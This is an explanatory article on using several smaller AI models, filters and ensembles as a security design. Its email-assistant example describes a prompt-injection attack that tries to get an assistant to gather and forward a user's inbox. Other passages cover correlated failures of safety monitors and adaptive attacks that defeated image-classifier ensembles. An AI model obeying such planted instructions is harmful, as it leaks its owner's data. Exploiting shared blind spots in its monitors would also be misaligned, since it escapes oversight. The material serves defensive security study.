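# Using several smaller AI models instead of one large model as a security design

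## What the design is and why it is proposed

Most products that use generative AI rely on one large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The model answers requests and, if the developer has connected it to other software, carries out actions such as sending a message or changing a file. Some engineers and security vendors recommend dividing this work among several smaller models instead, so that an attacker who defeats one does not gain control of the whole system.

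Using several smaller models instead of one large model is meant to make a successful attack less likely and to reduce the damage if one occurs. A system can gain either benefit without the other.

### An email assistant, built two ways

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of guidelines for developers, uses a program called Email-Bot as its main example. Email-Bot summarises new messages, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. In the simplest version, a single large model does all of this and has all of its owner's permissions. An attacker can send the owner a spam email containing an instruction for the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. If the model follows the instruction, nothing else prevents the leak, because the same model can both read the private mail and send messages.

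The security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

Besides theft, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists other aims an attacker might have with the same kind of assistant. These include sending mail in the victim's name, for example to ask a co-worker to approve something sensitive, and deleting or hiding a message the victim needs to see. The attacker can do any of this without access to the account, just by sending the victim an email or a calendar invitation.

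Now suppose engineers rebuild the assistant in four parts. A filter, which is a small model with no other job, inspects each incoming message and blocks those that look like attacks. A reader takes one message at a time and fills in a short form stating who wrote, what they want, and by what date. It cannot open other messages or send any. A writer drafts a reply from the form and material the owner has picked out. A sender, which can be ordinary program code, delivers the draft, but only to addresses the owner has approved.

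The filter may catch the spam email. If it does not, the planted sentence reaches a reader that cannot search the inbox or send anything. The reader can still fill in the form wrongly, and if the form has a free-text field, the attacker's words can reach the writer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that any isolated reader of this kind can still be manipulated, and that a reply based on its output may contain whatever the attacker put there, including new instructions aimed at a colleague's assistant. The filter therefore makes a successful attack less likely, and the division of permissions limits what the attacker gains if one succeeds.

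### Ways of combining models

The reader, the writer and the filter are all *specialised models*, which developers train or restrict to one task or a narrow group of tasks. The filter is a *guard classifier*, a separate model that judges whether to block a prompt or an answer.

In an *ensemble*, several models judge the same input, and the system averages their outputs or puts them to a vote. For example, three filters could each inspect every email, with two votes needed to block it. In a *cascade*, models run in order, and one that is cheap to run handles most inputs and passes the rest to a more expensive one. A *router* chooses, before any model answers, which one will handle a request.

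Cascades and routers are mainly ways to save money. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat both as methods of getting the best answers within a budget. As they describe it, a router's choice is final, so its success depends on predicting which model will do well. A cascade can examine an answer and go on to a larger model if that answer seems poor. For security, a router differs from an ensemble in that it sends a malicious request to one model instead of all of them. The attacker then has to beat only that model, and perhaps the router, to get the request sent to the weakest one.

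### Attacks, and how researchers count them

Two kinds of attack come up throughout the subject. A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim of a prompt injection such as the spam email.

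Prompt injection has proved hard to prevent because language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what follows, whereas a database can keep commands and stored data strictly apart. He thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed, and advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks.

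The usual term for that impact is *blast radius*, meaning how much data, money or equipment an attacker can reach after compromising one component. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines the effective blast radius as the harm that remains possible once security controls are in place. For the single-model assistant, it includes the whole inbox and everyone the owner can write to, while for the isolated reader it is limited to one message and one form.

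Researchers measure the likelihood of a successful attack by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The rate per attempt and the rate per task can differ greatly. If an attacker tries 100 wordings on each of ten tasks and exactly one wording works on each task, the success rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by tasks.

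Results also depend on the attacker. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that defences have repeatedly appeared strong against a fixed set of attacks, then failed against attacks tuned to them. A safeguard can always score well by blocking too much, so a fair test also counts *false refusals*, which are harmless requests that go unanswered because of a safeguard.

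### Variety, and the 2003 report on monoculture

Proponents of the design argue that different models fail on different inputs, that a narrow model has less to attack, that separate components can have separate permissions, and that small models are cheap enough to screen everything.

The oldest argument for using several models is that two models with different training or structure may have different weak points, so an input that fools one may not fool the other. *Co-failure* occurs when two or more models fail on the same input, and *transfer* occurs when an attack designed against one model also works on another.

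Security specialists worried about uniform systems long before language models existed. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses and worms. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread so fast because nearly every machine the worms reached had the same flaws.

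The report distinguishes two forms of protection. Redundancy means having a spare, such as a backup generator, and it works well against random faults. It does little against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because "having more computers with the same vulnerabilities cannot help". To protect against such attacks, Geer and colleagues wanted more than one kind of computer and more than one brand of operating system.

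The same distinction applies to AI models. Running ten copies of one filter protects against a hardware failure, but a sentence that gets past one copy will get past all ten. Vendors do not always make this distinction. Protect AI's *Specialized Models Beat Single LLMs for AI Security* (2025), a pitch for a suite of small classifiers, promises a lower risk of a "single point of failure" because operators can reload or recover each model separately. This is redundancy in the 2003 sense, which keeps the service running through a crash but may not stop one attack from getting past several of the classifiers.

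The monoculture report drew immediate criticism. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake after it appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The most serious objection was the expense. In Geer and Aucsmith's exchange *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that "Diversity has a cost". His example was an airline, which does not buy many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them, because standard equipment is cheaper to buy, run and maintain. In March 2006 Microsoft announced a partial solution, code-scrambling for Windows Vista, which introduced some variety between machines without requiring anyone to buy a second operating system.

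More recent work has applied the monoculture worry to AI, with some dissent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals with automated decisions in fields such as hiring and lending, warns against condemning uniform algorithms by "a quick analogy with agriculture". The warning is fair, because whether two models share weaknesses has to be measured and can't be inferred from their makers or names. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) accordingly treats variety as how differently attackers can break models, regardless of how differently developers built them.

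### Narrow tasks, separate permissions, cheap screening

The case for narrow models comes mostly from vendors and commentators. Joel Carusone of the software company NinjaOne, writing in Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, argues that models confined to one function behave more predictably, expose less data and are easier to audit. He adds that when such models are chained together, a fault in one stays contained. He cites a survey in which 80% of firms had seen AI agents take rogue actions, a figure that Business of Tech (2026) calls "poorly defined". He does not break the figure down by model size.

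His argument also joins two claims that need separate support. The first is that a model's limited ability prevents misuse, since a model that can only sort emails into categories cannot write malware for an attacker, whatever the attacker types. The second is about access, which a developer can restrict for a model of any size. The security company F5 takes the opposite view on size itself, writing in *The Next Big Thing Is Smaller Models* (2024) that smaller models are "not inherently more secure than large models" and face data leaks and adversarial attacks of their own. Neither Carusone nor F5 offers a test of whether smaller models are more secure.

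The case for separate permissions is stronger because it does not require any model to resist attack. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company would not let a stranger operate its internal tools, so a model that reads strangers' email should not operate them either. Meta's guidelines reach a similar conclusion by listing the powers the spam attack needs: taking in untrusted text, seeing private data, and sending messages or changing things. An assistant that lacks any one of them cannot complete the theft.

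Restricting an agent's actions without also restricting what it can read can leave sensitive data exposed. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can disclose in its replies, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted path.

None of this requires small models, or even different ones. Four copies of the same large model, each with its own restricted permissions, would contain the spam attack about as well as four specialised models. An ensemble of very different models that all held the owner's full permissions would not contain an attacker who had won the vote. Splitting the assistant into four parts also requires more orchestration and "glue code" (the software that joins components together), and RAND's *How AI Architecture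 Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to these.

The remaining argument is that smaller models cost less to run. Security products may have to examine billions of events a day, and Sophos' *Small world* says many companies cannot afford to run a large model at that volume. Protect AI uses classifiers based on BERT, a much smaller type of language model in wide use since 2018. In its own comparison, one of them scored 0.97 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, against 0.81 for a version of the language model Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters. That version of Qwen is also small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about how small models compare with large ones.

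A cascade increases the saving. Suppose a simple filter uses one unit of compute per message and a careful one uses 50. If the simple filter checks every message and passes on the 5% it flags as suspicious, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per message, compared with 50 if the careful filter checked them all.

### How much a second layer adds

"[E]veryone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", runs a complaint in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). For two layers that see the same input, where either can block it, there is an exact answer. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of attacks that each layer misses on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both miss as:

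joint failure = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' failures. The formula follows from textbook statistics. Each layer gets a score of 1 when it misses an attack and 0 when it stops one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint failure rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here p₁·p₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

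Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, ρ is zero and the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, and the joint rate rises to 5.5%.

| ρ | Attacks that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Average number of tries until one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
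| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% | about 31 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | about 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

(The last column assumes that each try is a fresh draw from the same pool of attacks.)

The argument from different failures depends on ρ, which matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. Real pairs can fall well between these extremes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent.

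A second layer can still help when ρ is positive. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and ρ is 0.5, the second still stops 45% of what the first lets through, which may be well worth the price of a small model. The same ρ can mean something different for another pair of layers. If one misses 10% and the other 30%, the rate at which both miss cannot exceed 10%, so ρ cannot rise above about 0.51. At a ρ of 0.5, the worse layer stops almost nothing that the better one misses.

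The formula does not cover every design. In the cascade costed above, the careful filter receives only what the cheap one flags as suspicious, so any attack the cheap filter does not flag gets through. If each stage independently misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, which is worse than either filter alone. The usual remedy is to set the cheap filter to pass on far more than it needs to, which reduces the saving. In designs where either filter can block a message, the problem is false refusals. Two filters that each stop 2% of harmless mail will together stop nearly 4% if their errors are independent.

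The correlation ρ depends on the inputs used to measure it as well as on the two models. It can be low on ordinary attacks even when a few rare inputs defeat both models, and an adaptive attacker searches for those inputs.

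## Whether different models make different mistakes

Software engineers tested the argument from variety long before anyone applied it to language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system acts on the output that most versions produce. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions will rarely fail on the same input, so a vote among three should be far more reliable than any single version.

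By the mid-1980s, designers of safety-critical systems were relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two such programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, switched its signals to red if its two programs disagreed.

### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. The researchers asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that uses radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared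 set could have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 output values for each case with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those cases.

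To find out how many joint failures to expect by chance, let pᵢ be the share of cases on which program i failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

If the 27 programs fail independently, the probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of pᵢ·P₀/(1 − pᵢ) over all of them, where pᵢ is the probability that program i fails and P₀ is the probability that none fail. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives this as about 127 cases in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected count, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

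Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of the 27 compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

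One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Programs can then fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on its own random half of those, and no program fails on anything else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and any two fail together on 0.25%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 0.0025%, a hundredth as many.

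### Several versions against one good version

The experiment started a dispute with some advocates of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these advocates of making inaccurate statements about their work. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was fairly cautious. They had tested one small application, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume versions fail independently, not that it fails.

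Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are still more reliable than a single good one, and worth the expense in the long run. The 1986 data give this some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that the programs in that experiment failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, while three programs voting together failed on an average of 0.0037%, or 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold, so correlation removed most of the potential gain but still left a large one.

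Littlewood and his co-authors doubted that the gain would always be so large. They also examined an experiment with 20 programs, tested in six conditions that included simulated sensor failures. Voting tended to help less when the programs were more reliable. It reduced failures 64-fold in a condition where the average program failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only about twofold where it failed on 0.004%. Their later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that variety increases reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much.

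In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models working through five coding tools, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of them made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of imperfect programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

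Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

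### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions.

In the smaller collection, called HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would give the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. In the larger collection, from the company Hugging Face, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the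 company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and his co-authors knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The researchers also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

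Agreement on wrong answers does not reveal how often two models are wrong together. A broader measure has to allow for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

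In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the score is 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

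Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In a design where one model checks another, the checker may therefore approve the errors it would have made itself.

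Both studies show an association across the models available by 2025, but neither establishes why the models' errors become more alike. Goel and his co-authors compared only answers to multiple-choice questions, because similarity between free-text answers is harder to measure.

### A ceiling on what combining models can achieve

A vote can still give the right answer when some members make the same mistake, provided enough others are right. When every member is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses β (beta) for the share of questions where this happens. Routers, cascades and majority votes all return an answer that one of their members gave, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A system that writes a new answer from several drafts could in principle exceed this limit.

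The ceiling also limits how much several models can improve on the best single model. If that model has accuracy a, the largest possible improvement is (1 − β) − a. Chen measured this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, so β was 0.052 and the ceiling was 0.948. The best single model scored 0.836, so a perfect router could have added 0.112.

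To find out whether models complement each other, developers usually measure the correlation between the errors of each pair. For two models, this correlation and the individual error rates are enough to calculate β, using the two-layer formula given earlier. They are not enough for three or more models, as an example with models A, B and C shows. Each row of the table represents a quarter of the questions.

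| Share of questions | Models that are wrong in pool 1 | Models that are wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A, B and C | None |
| 25% | A only | A and B |
| 25% | B only | A and C |
| 25% | C only | B and C |

In both pools, every model is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But β is 25% in pool 1 and zero in pool 2.

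The difference was noticeable in practice. From the pairwise correlations on MATH-500, a standard statistical model predicted a β of 0.021. A more detailed version that fitted every pair separately predicted 0.023, still less than half the observed 0.052. Chen attributes the excess to questions that are hard for every model at once. If a share π of questions defeats all the models, and each model independently misses a share α of the others, then for m models

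β = π + (1 − π)·αᵐ

With π at 5% and α at 10%, two models fail together on 5.95% of questions, three on about 5.1%, and ten on almost exactly 5%, so adding models after the second reduces shared failures very little. The mismatch between prediction and observation on MATH-500 also grew as models were added, from none with two models to a factor of about 2.5 with all 67.

Seventeen problems is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081. An error in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model appear to fail a question. Chen had to regrade the results after finding that an earlier program had marked down models that gave long answers. But in a competitive programming test, all 18 models also failed the same five of 63 problems.

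Even gains below the ceiling were hard to obtain. On a mixed set of questions with a pool of 15 models, a trained router scored 0.906, against 0.901 for the best single model. That gain was about 9% of the available improvement, and its confidence interval included zero. Three more sophisticated routers did no better. One, a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best model overall. When the best models disagree, it is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which one will be right. Chen did not train a router on the 67-model pool, so the result may not hold there.

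Weaker models can outvote a stronger one, and voting among models of unequal quality was often less accurate than using the best of them. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15-model pool, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and two points less accurate on easier ones.

### Evidence that variety can help

Some results are more favourable. On a multiple-choice version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. A router that always picked a model with the right answer could therefore, in principle, have scored 100%, compared with 84.6% for the best single model.

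Lucky guesses explain at least part of this. With four options per question, the chance that 52 models guessing at random would all miss is less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, ten of 79 questions received no correct answers, although each of the 79 had received at least one in multiple-choice form. A panel of five AI judges marked the written answers. A correct guess by one model is also of little use unless the system can identify which model made it.

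Combining different models improved accuracy when the models were of similar quality. Chen took six models with similar scores and compared votes among different models with votes among three separate answers from the best one. The mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and they were more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the data.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose varied groups of models without knowing the right answers in advance. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of responses compressed together. If two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes and the two joined together compress to 1,600, the second adds 600 bytes, so the distance between them is 0.6. They then used scrambled copies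 of the responses to adjust this distance for length and the mix of characters, so that the remainder would reflect how each model organises its text.

Pairs that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five and selected the 200 most varied. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equal ability. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. The number of questions that all five members got wrong fell by about 0.4 per 100. This modest improvement came from choosing models by their measured behavior rather than by their maker.

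Choosing models from different families is a cruder approach and can have a negligible effect on shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether simple claims were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with linear probes, which are classifiers that need very little compute. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

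The two-layer formula shows why the effect is limited. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. A small increase in either checker's error rate can cancel that benefit. Across individual pairs in the study, the share that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second checker would therefore learn more from testing its accuracy and how often it fails alongside the first than from knowing its model family.

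### From ordinary errors to attacks

All these results concern ordinary errors. Nobody designed the exam questions or radar cases to defeat the systems that received them, so a β of 5% on mathematics does not mean that 5% of attacks would defeat every model. The correlations between models' errors could also be higher or lower under attack. For example, two models that seldom miss the same mathematics problems could both obey the same hidden instruction. Finding out whether an attack on one model also works on another requires separate tests.

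The results do rule out assuming that models fail independently because they have different makers. Shared weaknesses matter more when an attacker is looking for them. In the 1986 experiment, eight programs failed together on only two cases in a million. A system built from eight such programs would almost never encounter one of those cases by chance, but an enemy who could choose the radar echoes would need to find only one and could then use it repeatedly.

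The ceiling still applies when an attacker is involved, because it follows from arithmetic. For a set of filters, β becomes the share of attacks that every filter misses. If any one filter can block a message, the system misses exactly that share. If blocking requires a majority, the system also misses attacks that get past most of the filters but not all. Letting any filter block a message therefore stops the most attacks but also causes more false refusals, so a low β is useful only if harmless messages still get through.

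## Ensembles of image classifiers against altered images

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, for example as a car when a person still sees a dog.

Researchers proposed a series of ensembles between 2017 and 2024 as a defence, because a change that fools one network might not fool the others. An ensemble could make a successful attack less likely, but it could not limit the damage, since a wrong classification goes straight to whatever system relies on it. Other researchers designed attacks against these ensembles and found far less protection than the first tests had suggested.

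### How an attacker finds the change

In most of these tests the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can calculate how its output depends on each pixel. A *loss* function L measures how far the output is from the correct label, and its gradient ∇L shows which changes to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. The attacker makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process many times:

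next picture = Proj(current picture + α·sign(∇L))

Here α is the size of each step, and Proj moves any pixel value that has strayed too far from the original back to the limit. A common limit is 8/255, or eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale for the brightness of each colour.

The usual measure of success is *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The measured figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Most tests use small standard collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain colour photographs 32 pixels square in 10 and 100 categories.

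### Three combined defences, 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations, using up to 100 images from each dataset.

The first, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling altered pictures from normal ones, but the attacks they tested were not designed to evade the defence. Warren He and colleagues found a successful alteration for every picture they tried.

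They also measured the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each value. On CIFAR-10, beating the full combination took an average change of 0.60, compared with 0.21 for an undefended classifier and 0.95 for colour reduction alone. The combination appeared easier to beat than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction alone had not found the smallest change that would work.

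The second defence used one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the categories, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of tampering. On MNIST, the attackers chose a wrong digit at random for each picture and got the general classifier and every relevant specialist to agree on it. The average change was 2.50, 81% more than a single classifier required, so the specialists did make the attack somewhat harder. He et al. call this change imperceptible, but it would be about 23 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly.

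The third defence combined three detectors that different teams had developed separately, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it as altered. On CIFAR-10, this raised the change needed for a successful attack from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still less than one brightness level per value when spread evenly.

Attacks transferred between the detectors, which helps to explain this. Pictures designed to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on which detector they were designed for and which they were tested on. One detector was much easier to fool than the other two. Pictures designed for either of those two fooled it more than 90% of the time, but pictures designed for it fooled them only about a fifth of the time.

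### An ensemble trained for diversity, 2019

Two years later, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to reduce transfer by training the networks together. They encouraged the networks to disagree about the wrong answers, because disagreement about the right one would make the ensemble less accurate. Given a picture of a dog, all three networks should favour "dog", but one might divide the remaining probability among car, frog and ship, and another among plane, truck and cat.

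To measure this, they listed each network's scores for the wrong categories, scaled each list to length 1 and calculated

diversity = det(MᵀM)

where each column of M is one network's list. For two networks whose lists form an angle θ, this equals 1 − cos²θ. It is zero if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no categories in common. Training rewarded a high value, along with a more even spread of probability in the ensemble's average.

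The method added about 10% to training time and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, when no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, three networks trained this way had a robust accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for three ordinary networks.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested this ensemble and 12 other defences, and defeated all 13. They noticed that Pang and colleagues had used attacks of only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. Such an attack can reach the limit only if no step goes in the wrong direction.

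Making the steps three times larger cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Attacking each picture three times, from different random starting points, reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then added an attack that starts from a picture the ensemble already gets wrong and moves back towards the original. This lowered robust accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack lowered it to zero.

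They also tested an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the picture and the pattern of answers identifies the category. Its designers had reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, but it fell below 5% in the re-test.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere", 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, and the system combines these predictions. The idea came from observing that when an attack changes a network's final answer from dog to car, the earlier layers' predictions often stay closer to dog.

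The ensemble did not average its members' predictions, because an attacker could push one member's score high enough to outweigh all the others. Suppose two members score a picture 5 for cat and 0 for dog, and the attacker gets a third to score it 0 for cat and 30 for dog. The averages are 3.3 for cat and 10 for dog, so the ensemble would label the picture a dog.

Their alternative, CrossMax, first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores. Then, within each category, it subtracts the highest of the resulting scores from all of them. Finally, it takes the median, or another middle-ranking score, for each category. In the example, the cat scores become 0, 0 and −30 and the dog scores become −5, −5 and 0. The medians are 0 and −5, so cat wins.

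Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at the 8/255 limit. This was close to the best defences on CIFAR-10 and better than any other on CIFAR-100, without the usual computationally intensive training on altered images. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as still a popular benchmark.

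Within months, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with its designers' published code, which produces a somewhat weaker version than the best one in the original paper, and attacked 100 pictures from each collection. Each of the last three attacks in the table builds on the one above it.

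| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, designed on a copy that uses plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of the re-test overstated the damage because a programming error allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the table gives the corrected results.

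### Why the attacks worked

An ensemble has many members but gives one answer, and an attacker can treat the calculation that produces this answer as a single function. If K networks give outputs F₁ to F_K, the average is

F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_K)/K

and its gradient is the average of the members' gradients. The attacker can run the usual procedure on F, at about K times the computing cost per step. There is no need to fool one network first and hope that the result transfers. He and colleagues did something similar with the three detectors. They merged them with the classifier into one function that had an extra category, "altered", and then ran an ordinary attack to reach any other wrong category.

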